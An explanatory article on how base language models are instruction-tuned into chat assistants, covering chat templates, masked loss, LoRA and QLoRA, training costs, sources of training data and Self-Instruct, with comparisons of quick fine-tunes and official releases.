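# Instruction tuning: how base language models become chat assistants, and how quick fine-tunes compare with official releases

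## What is a base model, and why does it not behave like an assistant?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents. This produces a *base model*, which can take the start of a document and write a plausible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude began as base models, and their developers then trained them further to answer questions and hold conversations. This later training is called *post-training*. Its simplest part is *instruction tuning*, in which the model trains on pairs of instructions and good responses. The result is an *instruct model*, also called a chat model.

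Companies like Meta and Alibaba release many of their models for anyone to download, often in both base and instruct versions. An outsider can redo the tuning on the base model with their own examples and a small budget. Whether the result is good, and whether it is safe to put in front of users, depends on how much the extra training has to accomplish, which depends on what the base model can already do.

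### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process text, a separate piece of software cuts it into *tokens*: common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks, all from a fixed list with tens of thousands of entries. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each entry on the list is to come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, sticks it on the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single steps:

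$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in the formula refers to questions, answers or helpfulness.

The model computes the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the *weights* are the adjustable numbers in those operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and that each weight sets the strength of one connection. During *pretraining*, the software runs text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for each stretch of text in the collection.

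*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made this approach famous, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from a more selective set of web pages, from books and from Wikipedia. Pretraining a leading model now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

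Developers spend that much on next-word prediction because good predictions require a wide range of knowledge and skills. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that poses 347 × 28 and then starts on a worked solution. To continue it with the right digits, a model needs some procedure for multiplication. Other documents require it to know facts or the rules of chess, or to follow the plot of a story.

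### One question, two correct continuations

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an instruct model answers that it is Paris. This example is from the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training.

The first output is a plausible continuation, because many documents that begin with that line are quizzes and worksheets, where another question follows. It doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that plenty of websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so a base model will sometimes produce "Paris" too. Which continuation appears depends on the probabilities the model assigns and on chance in sampling.

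The instruct model also predicts the next text, but its later training consisted of conversations in which a reply follows each question, so the most likely text after a question is now a reply. Each model's output is a good prediction for the kind of text it last trained on.

The base model's behaviour gets more annoying with longer requests. According to Fortune (2022), if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well begin writing phrases similar to the request.

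Conversely, instruct models can fail to simply continue a text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue in the same style. The base models continued them, but the instruct models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it. The researchers had to add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, that told them to carry on writing. Newer base models may have absorbed a fair amount of chatbot output during pretraining, which makes the contrast less clear.

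### What has to change

To turn the one kind of model into the other, training has to instil a few habits:

- The model has to answer a request instead of extending it.
- It has to keep to one speaker. For a base model, a conversation is just another document, so after the assistant's reply it will happily generate the user's next message, and then a reply to that. Developers mark the speakers with a fixed text format, the chat template.
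- It has to stop at the end of its turn. A base model keeps generating until it either produces the token for the end of a document or runs out of room.
- It has to decline some requests.

A base model can quickly learn to answer, stick to one role and stop, which are largely matters of format. The RLHF Book has an exercise that fine-tunes a base model with about one billion weights on a small set of example conversations and prints its output every 50 training steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled speaker markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

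Refusal is harder, because no format determines which requests a model should refuse. A base model refuses only when the preceding text makes a refusal likely. Training it to follow instructions can make it better at following harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and described reliable refusal as an open research problem. Some developers withhold their base models for similar reasons. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft withheld the base model of Phi-4 because of safety concerns.

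### Useful work without any training

People got real work out of base models before instruction tuning existed. The trick is to write the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the thing you want. For the capital of France, a prompt could look like this:

```
Spain: Madrid
Japan: Tokyo
France:
```

Anything other than "Paris" would now be a strange way to continue. This is *few-shot prompting*: the prompt contains worked examples of the task, and the weights stay as they are. Brown and colleagues compared it with one-shot prompting (a single example) and zero-shot prompting (only an instruction in plain language). For the few-shot condition they typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

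| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Every column shows the same model. Its WebQuestions score nearly triples with ten to a hundred examples in the prompt, which can't have contained the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the pretraining text, and that the examples let GPT-3 adapt. If so, much of the low zero-shot score is due to the prompt not making clear what the test called for.

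The LAMBADA benchmark shows the same thing. The right answer is always the final word of a sentence, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the sentence must end after one more word, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Adding several fill-in-the-blank examples to the prompt fixes this. A single example gave worse results than none, perhaps because the model needs several to pick up the pattern.

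The method can even produce a crude chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic that put fourteen helpful conversations before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. This required no training, but the examples take up space in every prompt. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives that as one reason to prefer fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Another is that fine-tuned models follow instructions better.

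### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The term "instruction tuning" dates from 2021, when Wei, Bosma and colleagues, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried to remove the need for examples in the prompt. They took a Google base model with 137 billion weights and 62 existing research datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as a plain instruction, then trained the model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters and held back whole clusters for testing, so that a model tested on translation, for example, had trained on no translation data. With the best-performing wording of each instruction, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

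FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. An instruction adds little when the task already looks like ordinary text continuation. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

A month later, Sanh and colleagues published T0, which used the same idea with a larger variety of prompts from 36 contributors. T0 had only 11 billion weights, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. This seems to conflict with the finding that tuning hurts small models, but the two projects used different architectures and prompts, so size alone may not explain the harm.

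FLAN and T0 both relied on academic datasets, which differed from what people asked models to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly half of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for some sort of open-ended writing, and only 3.5% asked for classification. The team tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labelers, then on the labelers' rankings of model outputs, and named the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the largest version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a baseline trained only on the labelers' written responses, while GPT-3 models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data lost about 70%.

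ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series. The main novelty was training data in which human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. When asked about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT described the visit as if it had happened, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506.

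All of these OpenAI models ran on the company's own servers. Outsiders could join in once there were strong *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) recounts that Meta's Llama and the early models of the French company Mistral were the usual starting points through most of 2023. Stanford's Alpaca was one of the first instruct models that outsiders made from Llama. Since then, Chinese models have become the main starting points. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. These figures cover models with more than five downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The cutoff matters because the site has more than two million public models, about half of them with fewer than 200 downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

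### Quick fine-tunes and official releases

Post-training now extends well beyond FLAN's method. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) sorts the methods into three families. Supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming, and an automatic check scores each attempt.

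An *official release* is the instruct model that the base model's developer publishes, usually after a long programme that uses several of these methods. A *quick fine-tune* is a model that someone, usually an outsider, tunes in hours or a few days on one or a few GPUs.

Many quick fine-tunes start from an official instruct model rather than a base model. This is easy to miss on Hugging Face, which labels a model's parent "base_model" even when the parent is an instruct model. A model's descent can also involve more than one step. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method for tracing ancestry, and some of its test cases are models with two ancestors. When a hobbyist is said to have built a good chatbot over a weekend, it helps to check the parent first. If the parent was an instruct model, its developer had already trained it to answer and to stop, and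 probably to refuse some requests.

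## How does instruction tuning work, step by step?

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but trains on different text. The developer writes conversations out as documents, runs the base model on them, and adjusts its weights to make the assistant's lines more likely.

Suppose a user asks where the Louvre is, and the assistant replies "Paris, France". The user then asks when it opened as a museum, and the assistant replies "In 1793". The dataset stores this as a list of four messages, each with a role and some text. A language model can only process a single sequence of tokens, so the list has to become one sequence that still shows who wrote each message.

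### The chat template

The *chat template* is a short script that does this conversion. It goes through the messages in order and wraps each one in special tokens, which are entries on the model's token list reserved for marking boundaries. The RLHF Book prints a widely used template with one token that opens a message and another that closes it. The role name follows the opening marker as ordinary text. With a system prompt at the front, the Louvre conversation turns into this sequence:

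| Piece of the sequence, in order | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| Beginning-of-sequence token | No |
| Opening marker, "system", the standing instruction, closing marker | No |
| Opening marker, "user", the question about the place, closing marker | No |
| Opening marker, "assistant" | No |
| "Paris, France", closing marker | **Yes** |
| Opening marker, "user", the question about the year, closing marker | No |
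| Opening marker, "assistant" | No |
| "In 1793", closing marker | **Yes** |

The beginning-of-sequence token marks the start of a document, and a base model has already learned it in pretraining. The opening marker and role name show whose text comes next. The closing marker marks the end of a message. It matters most after the assistant's text, because the software stops generating text and waits for the user when the model produces it.

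When someone uses the finished model, the software adds the opening marker and the word "assistant" to the end of the prompt. The model therefore never needs to generate them, and the most likely next token is the first word of a reply.

Templates differ between models. The template for Tülu, a family of openly documented instruct models, ends the reply with the end-of-text token the base model already had. Llama 3 puts the role name between two header markers, which appear in sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Using the same template in training and afterwards matters more than which template is chosen. Developers usually store the template in the configuration of the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), so other people's programs can apply it automatically.

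### The masked loss

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the training text, and training consists of lowering it. As in pretraining, the software runs the whole example through the model and looks up the probability the model gave to each actual next token, given the correct text before it. The model doesn't write any replies at this stage.

Pretraining computes the loss on every token, but instruction tuning usually *masks* everything except the assistant's replies. The training code for *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, labels each system and user token −100, which tells the software to leave that token out of the loss. The model still uses the masked text as context for the reply, but it isn't trained to write users' questions.

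If $R$ is the set of positions that hold response tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In words, take the natural logarithm of the probability of each response token, flip the sign, and average. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Here are some invented but plausible probabilities for the first reply:

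| Response token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| , | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| France | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Closing marker | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| **Mean** | | **1.15** |

Half of the total comes from the closing marker. At a probability of 0.1, the model would continue after "France" nine times out of ten, maybe with a paragraph about the museum or an invented question from the user. If training raises that probability to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.60 and the model stops nine times out of ten. This removes most of the rambling without changing the model's knowledge of Paris.

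Training also corrects the worst predictions most strongly. A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, so the push on the closing marker has size 0.9, while the push on "France" is only 0.2. A base model has hardly ever seen a chat template, so its worst predictions are often about format. This is probably part of why the small model in the RLHF Book's exercise learned to stop within a few hundred steps.

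### The training loop

The software next computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. Too large a rate makes the weights overshoot and can severely degrade the model, while too small a rate barely changes it. Real training runs use optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight using running averages of earlier gradients.

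The gradient from a single example is noisy, so the software averages the gradients from a *batch* of examples before each update. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*.

Published recipes vary a lot in scale. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a coding model from the software company JetBrains, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. At the small end, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned models on data from customers of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for businesses. These are their settings for updating all of a model's weights:

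| | Mellum 2 Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 47 billion tokens over all epochs | 3.4 billion tokens | 5,000 examples |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00008 | about 0.00003 |
| Batch | 8.4 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 16 or 64 examples |

Mellum 2's run comes to around 5,600 updates, and the small one to roughly 80 to 300. Mellum 2's learning rate rises over the first 100 updates to a peak one-tenth as high as in pretraining, then falls to a tenth of that peak. According to the RLHF Book, instruction tuning typically uses a learning rate one to two orders of magnitude below pretraining's because the dataset is small and the starting weights are already good.

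Large runs also use *packing*, which puts several examples end to end in one row of a batch. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block of numbers, so without packing, shorter examples are padded to the length of the longest. Four examples of 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 tokens would then fill 4,000 positions, half of them empty. Packed, they fit in one row of 2,000. The batch can then hold more useful text, which makes the gradient less noisy and allows a higher learning rate. The RLHF Book gives this as part of the explanation for Olmo 3's relatively high learning rate. Unless the software blocks it, the model will use unrelated examples earlier in the row as context.

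When a conversation has several replies, training can count all of them, as the table for the Louvre example does, or count only the last and treat everything before it as context. Mellum 2 uses both methods. Its Instruct version trains on every reply, while its Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, trains only on the last. To make use of the earlier replies too, the developers split each conversation into as many as five training examples that end at different points.

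Developers also repeat some data more often than the rest during training. Early versions of Mellum 2 consistently introduced themselves as an assistant made by Google, although no Google model had generated any of the training data. Its developers added a small set of dialogues in which the model gives its correct name, and trained on them three times as often as on the other data.

### Training on the user's text as well

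Masking the user's text is a convention, and it isn't obviously the best choice. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested the alternative. They computed the loss over the instructions as well as the responses, leaving out only the fixed tokens of the template, and tuned Llama 2 7B both ways on seven datasets. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They cover five of the seven datasets, in per cent:

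| Dataset | Examples | Responses only | Instructions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

The two doublings are less dramatic than they look because they start from models that lost about 95% of their comparisons. Choosing a better dataset made far more difference than changing the training loss.

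Shi and colleagues found that training on the instructions as well as the responses helps most when instructions are long and responses short, and when there are few examples. They attribute this to reduced overfitting. Short responses give the model few tokens to learn from, so it soon memorises them, and the instructions supply more text to predict. On the LIMA dataset, training on the instructions too gave a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower one on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32), which fits this explanation. But LIMA's win rate didn't improve, even though it was by far the smallest dataset, possibly because its responses are long.

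A follow-up study, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 in the loss. It tested 35 combinations of weights for each of five base models on each of three datasets, training 525 models in total. Based on average scores across five benchmarks, ordinary masking was not the best combination for any of the 15 model and dataset pairs, and giving all tokens full weight was best for only one. The best combination beat ordinary masking by an average of 6.55%.

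That number is inflated, because picking the best of 35 after seeing the benchmark scores will nearly always produce some gain. The gains also varied widely by model and dataset. Mistral 7B gained 20% on one dataset and under 2% on the other two, and Llama 3.2 3B gained less than 2% on all three. On individual benchmarks, the best weight for the prompt was zero in 32 of 75 cases.

A small loss weight on the prompt is worth trying when the data has long prompts and short answers, but it is unlikely to make up for a bad dataset. The 151-million-parameter Turkish chat model in *ufakzeka-1* (2026) uses a prompt weight of 0.2.

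### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Everything so far applies whichever weights the optimizer is allowed to change. *Full fine-tuning* changes all of them, and the trouble with that is memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out that training has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weights themselves. For a model with 8 billion weights, a common setup looks like this:

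| Stored on the GPU | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 16 GB |
| Adam's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 | 64 GB |
| **Sum** | **12** | **96 GB** |

This is already more than the 80 GB on a typical data-centre GPU. Many setups also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which adds 32 GB, and the intermediate results of each pass take up memory too. Storing the running averages in 8 bits cuts them from 64 GB to 16 GB. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used such an optimizer to train models with up to 8 billion weights on one 94 GB GPU per run.

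*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of the problem by freezing the original weights. A model's weights sit in large matrices. For each matrix $W$ that LoRA adapts, it adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, $B$ has 4096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4096 columns. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$, so it can adjust every entry, but only in patterns that $r$ pairs of vectors can express. $r$ is called the *rank*, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins exactly at the base model.

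At rank 16, the two thin matrices hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers. Full fine-tuning would train all 16.8 million entries of $W$, 128 times as many.

The saving is similar across a whole model. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.7 billion added numbers for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, with LoRA on every layer, which implies about 44 million at rank 16. At 16 bytes each, to cover gradients and running averages, the added numbers take up only 0.7 GB on top of the 16 GB of frozen weights.

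*QLoRA* shrinks the frozen part as well. It stores the original weights in 4 bits instead of 16, so 8 billion of them take up about 4 GB. The software expands each block of weights back to 16 bits when a calculation uses it. The adapter (the matrices $A$ and $B$) stays at higher precision. The rounding loses a little accuracy and the expansion takes extra time, but a model of this size fits on a good gaming GPU.

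LoRA also saves computation, though less than it saves memory. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning needs $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last $N^2$ and adds $6Nr$ for the thin matrices. With $N$ = 4096 and $r$ = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

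After training, a developer can add $BA$ to the original weights, and the model then runs at its usual speed. The developer can also keep the adapter separate, which lets one server hold a single copy of the base model and switch between many small adapters.

### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each setup. When two conditions were met, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size.

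First, LoRA has to cover all the layers. Early users adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. Most of a model's weights are in its other layers, and Thinking Machines Lab got clearly worse results when it adapted only attention, even with the same number of trainable values.

Second, the adapter has to be big enough for the data. The article cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and puts typical training text at no more than about 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, a 44-million-number adapter could memorise about 88 million tokens, which is ample for a few thousand conversations but far short of Olmo 3's 3.4 billion tokens. Useful learning requires much less capacity than memorising, so the practical limit is higher. Beyond that limit, LoRA gradually falls behind full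 fine-tuning. It also handles very large batches less well.

O'Neill and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Full fine-tuning had lower or equal loss in all 72 comparisons, but the median LoRA run achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap narrowed as models got larger. When an AI judge graded the outputs on the customers' tasks, LoRA did as well or better. A LoRA rank of 8 was slightly too small for these jobs, and raising it above 64 gained almost nothing.

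These experiments mostly used LoRA to specialise models that were already assistants, so the results are weaker evidence about turning a base model into an assistant than they appear. The larger models in the study were official instruct releases, and the 8-billion-weight ones scored 0.78 on a test of instruction following before any tuning, which is too high for a base model. The Thinking Machines Lab experiments are more relevant because they included base models and general instruction data, but they measured loss, not the quality of conversations.

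LoRA can easily look bad if the learning rate is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or 15 times in short runs. O'Neill and colleagues got a ratio of 33 and found that 0.001 worked well for LoRA at every size. By either estimate, a learning rate copied from a full fine-tuning recipe will be far too low for LoRA.

The learning rate can also be set too high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a classification task, with 15 runs of each at learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA scored 82.6%. But the rate chosen for LoRA was four times its best value, which lowered its validation score by 3.4 points. The equivalent error lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.2 points. So LoRA's 2-point deficit could easily be due to the learning rate.

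The same problem affects the many published improvements on LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers in this area reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine of its variants, all ten performed within 1–2% of each other, so a beginner can safely ignore the variants.

### Common failures

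A chat model is trained with one template, or set of markers, and may not work properly with another. If a program wraps the user's message in a different format, the model may ramble like a base model. A subtler mistake is leaving out the opening marker for the assistant's turn, after which the model may continue as the user. A mismatch can also ruin training. Masking code often searches for the assistant's opening marker to find where a reply begins. If the template has changed, the search finds nothing and there are no response tokens to train on. The quickest check is to print one fully formatted example and read it, along with its mask.

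**The end token can go untrained** if the loss mask covers it, and the model then gets no practice in stopping. Many scripts also use the end token as padding, so when they mask the padding, they mask the real end of the reply too. Cutting long examples to a maximum length also removes their endings. When packing examples, Mellum 2's developers dropped those that didn't fit instead of truncating them. LoRA can cause a similar problem because its usual setup freezes the table that holds a vector for each token. If the base model never saw the new markers in pretraining, their vectors stay close to random.

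*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* shows how much of a model's measured performance can depend on stopping. It trained Olmo 3 7B on long reasoning examples, always with 51,200 updates, and then posed hard science questions:

| Training | Answers that reached an end | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 examples, 1 epoch | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 12,800 examples, 4 epochs | 62% | 28% | 46% |
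| 3,200 examples, 16 epochs | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy tripled, but among the finished answers it hardly moved. Nearly all of the improvement came from getting to the end.

A model trained for too many epochs overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise its examples. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the loss on unseen examples reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose in every case. Replacing a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%.

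The reasoning experiment, where 16 epochs succeeded, measured something different, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result. O'Neill and colleagues also saw their judged task scores hold steady or rise through eight epochs while the loss got worse, so a rising loss doesn't always mean worse answers. Long reasoning traces may also need more repetition before a model learns to finish them. For ordinary chat data, one to three epochs is a sensible starting point, with a check of the model's outputs before deciding on more.

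Extra training can also cause forgetting, which is damage to abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise. O'Neill and colleagues tested for this with IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. One fully tuned Qwen3 8B model scored 0.73 after two epochs of customer-support data and 0.34 after eight. Training on any one of the four customer tasks also lowered the scores on the other three.

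LoRA is known for limiting forgetting, because a 2024 study of code and maths training found that it learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. More recent results are mixed. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently among six methods that train few parameters. But its advantage over full fine-tuning often disappears. O'Neill and colleagues measured similar losses on IFEval for both, and *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found comparable forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small model learned about 190 new medical questions with either method. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, it forgot 264 after full fine-tuning and 286 after LoRA. LoRA seems to forget less mainly when it also learns less.

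A more direct remedy for forgetting is to mix in some pretraining text. The training data for *ufakzeka-1* includes 15% pretraining text, and its developers cite evidence that this also improves the fine-tuning itself.

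## How quickly and cheaply can a base model be tuned into a chat model?

Turning a base model with 8 billion weights into a basic chat model can cost less than $10 in GPU time if the training examples already exist and the run works the first time.

Full fine-tuning takes three multiplications per weight for each training token, and each multiplication comes with an addition. That makes six operations, so to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens, a GPU has to perform about

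$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. Take 50,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and go through them three times. That makes 75 million tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (75 \times 10^6) = 3.6 \times 10^{18}$$

An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a well-optimised training program, roughly 40% of its rated maximum. At that speed, the job takes 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the job would cost $6.25 to $7.50.

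Full fine-tuning would need two GPUs because of its memory use, while LoRA fits on one. Two GPUs finish in about half the time for about the same money.

The cost grows in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same examples would cost about $60. One pass over the 3.4 billion tokens of instruction data for Olmo 3 7B Instruct would take about 100 GPU-hours and cost less than $300. So the final run of instruction tuning can be a minor expense even for an official release.

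### What the estimate leaves out

Real runs are often slower. Rank and colleagues print the log of an AI agent that tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google base model, with LoRA on 203,178 programming examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% of the way through its two epochs, a rate of about 27,000 examples an hour. It then hit a time limit. At the speed assumed above, a model of this size would process 120,000 examples of 500 tokens in an hour. Longer examples may explain some of the gap, but inefficient software probably explains a lot of it. At the agent's pace, the 8-billion-weight job would take about 11 hours and still cost only around $30.

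The agent then had to start again with a tenth of the data. Failed runs like this are normal, and so are repeat runs to compare learning rates or datasets. Ten attempts at the original job would cost $60 to $75. Each finished model also has to answer a set of test questions, and a person or another AI model has to grade the answers.

The examples can cost far more than any of this. If people wrote all 50,000 of them and spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. At $20 an hour, that would cost $167,000, more than 20,000 times the GPU bill. This is why most cheap chat models rely on text that another model wrote.

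### Where the examples come from

*Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a 2025 survey of instruction tuning by Han, Yang and colleagues, groups examples by whether they come from people, stronger models or the model being tuned.

Hired writers, like InstructGPT's labelers, give the developer control over style and accuracy, but they are slow and expensive.

*Distillation* replaces the human writer with a stronger model, the teacher. Given a set of instructions $X$, the dataset is simply

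$$D = \{(x, \text{teacher}(x)) : x \in X\}$$

The developer sends each instruction to the teacher model, saves the reply and trains the smaller model on the pair. The dataset therefore includes the teacher's errors and mannerisms. Some AI companies' terms of service restrict this practice.

Conversations that users share online combine requests written by people with replies written by a chatbot. The requests are more realistic than a model's guesses at what people want. Training on the replies is a form of distillation, but the developer doesn't have to pay to query the teacher model because users have already run the queries.

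Instructions can also come from ordinary web pages. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes Web Reconstruction, in which a model uses a page either as material for an instruction or as a draft response. When the page is a draft response, the model infers an instruction it could answer, then cleans up the response. Jiang's other method, Lion, identifies instructions that the student model handles badly and has the teacher model generate more like them.

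### Self-Instruct, step by step

The usual way to generate instructions in bulk goes back to Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. They used plain GPT-3 to generate its own training data, with no stronger teacher. Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example, and then repeated these steps:

1. **Generate instructions.** The program picks eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and writes them as a numbered list. The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 adds a ninth task and often several more.
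2. **Sort them.** GPT-3 decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 sorted examples to imitate.
3. **Generate inputs and outputs.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input first, if the task needs one, and then the answer. This works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences, so nearly every answer would have been the same. For these tasks the program reverses the order: GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one.
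4. **Filter.** The program drops a new instruction if its wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool (a score of 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 1). It also drops tasks about images, instructions of implausible length, and outputs that merely repeat the input. The instructions that survive join the pool for the next round.

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all acceptable in 54% of the examples.

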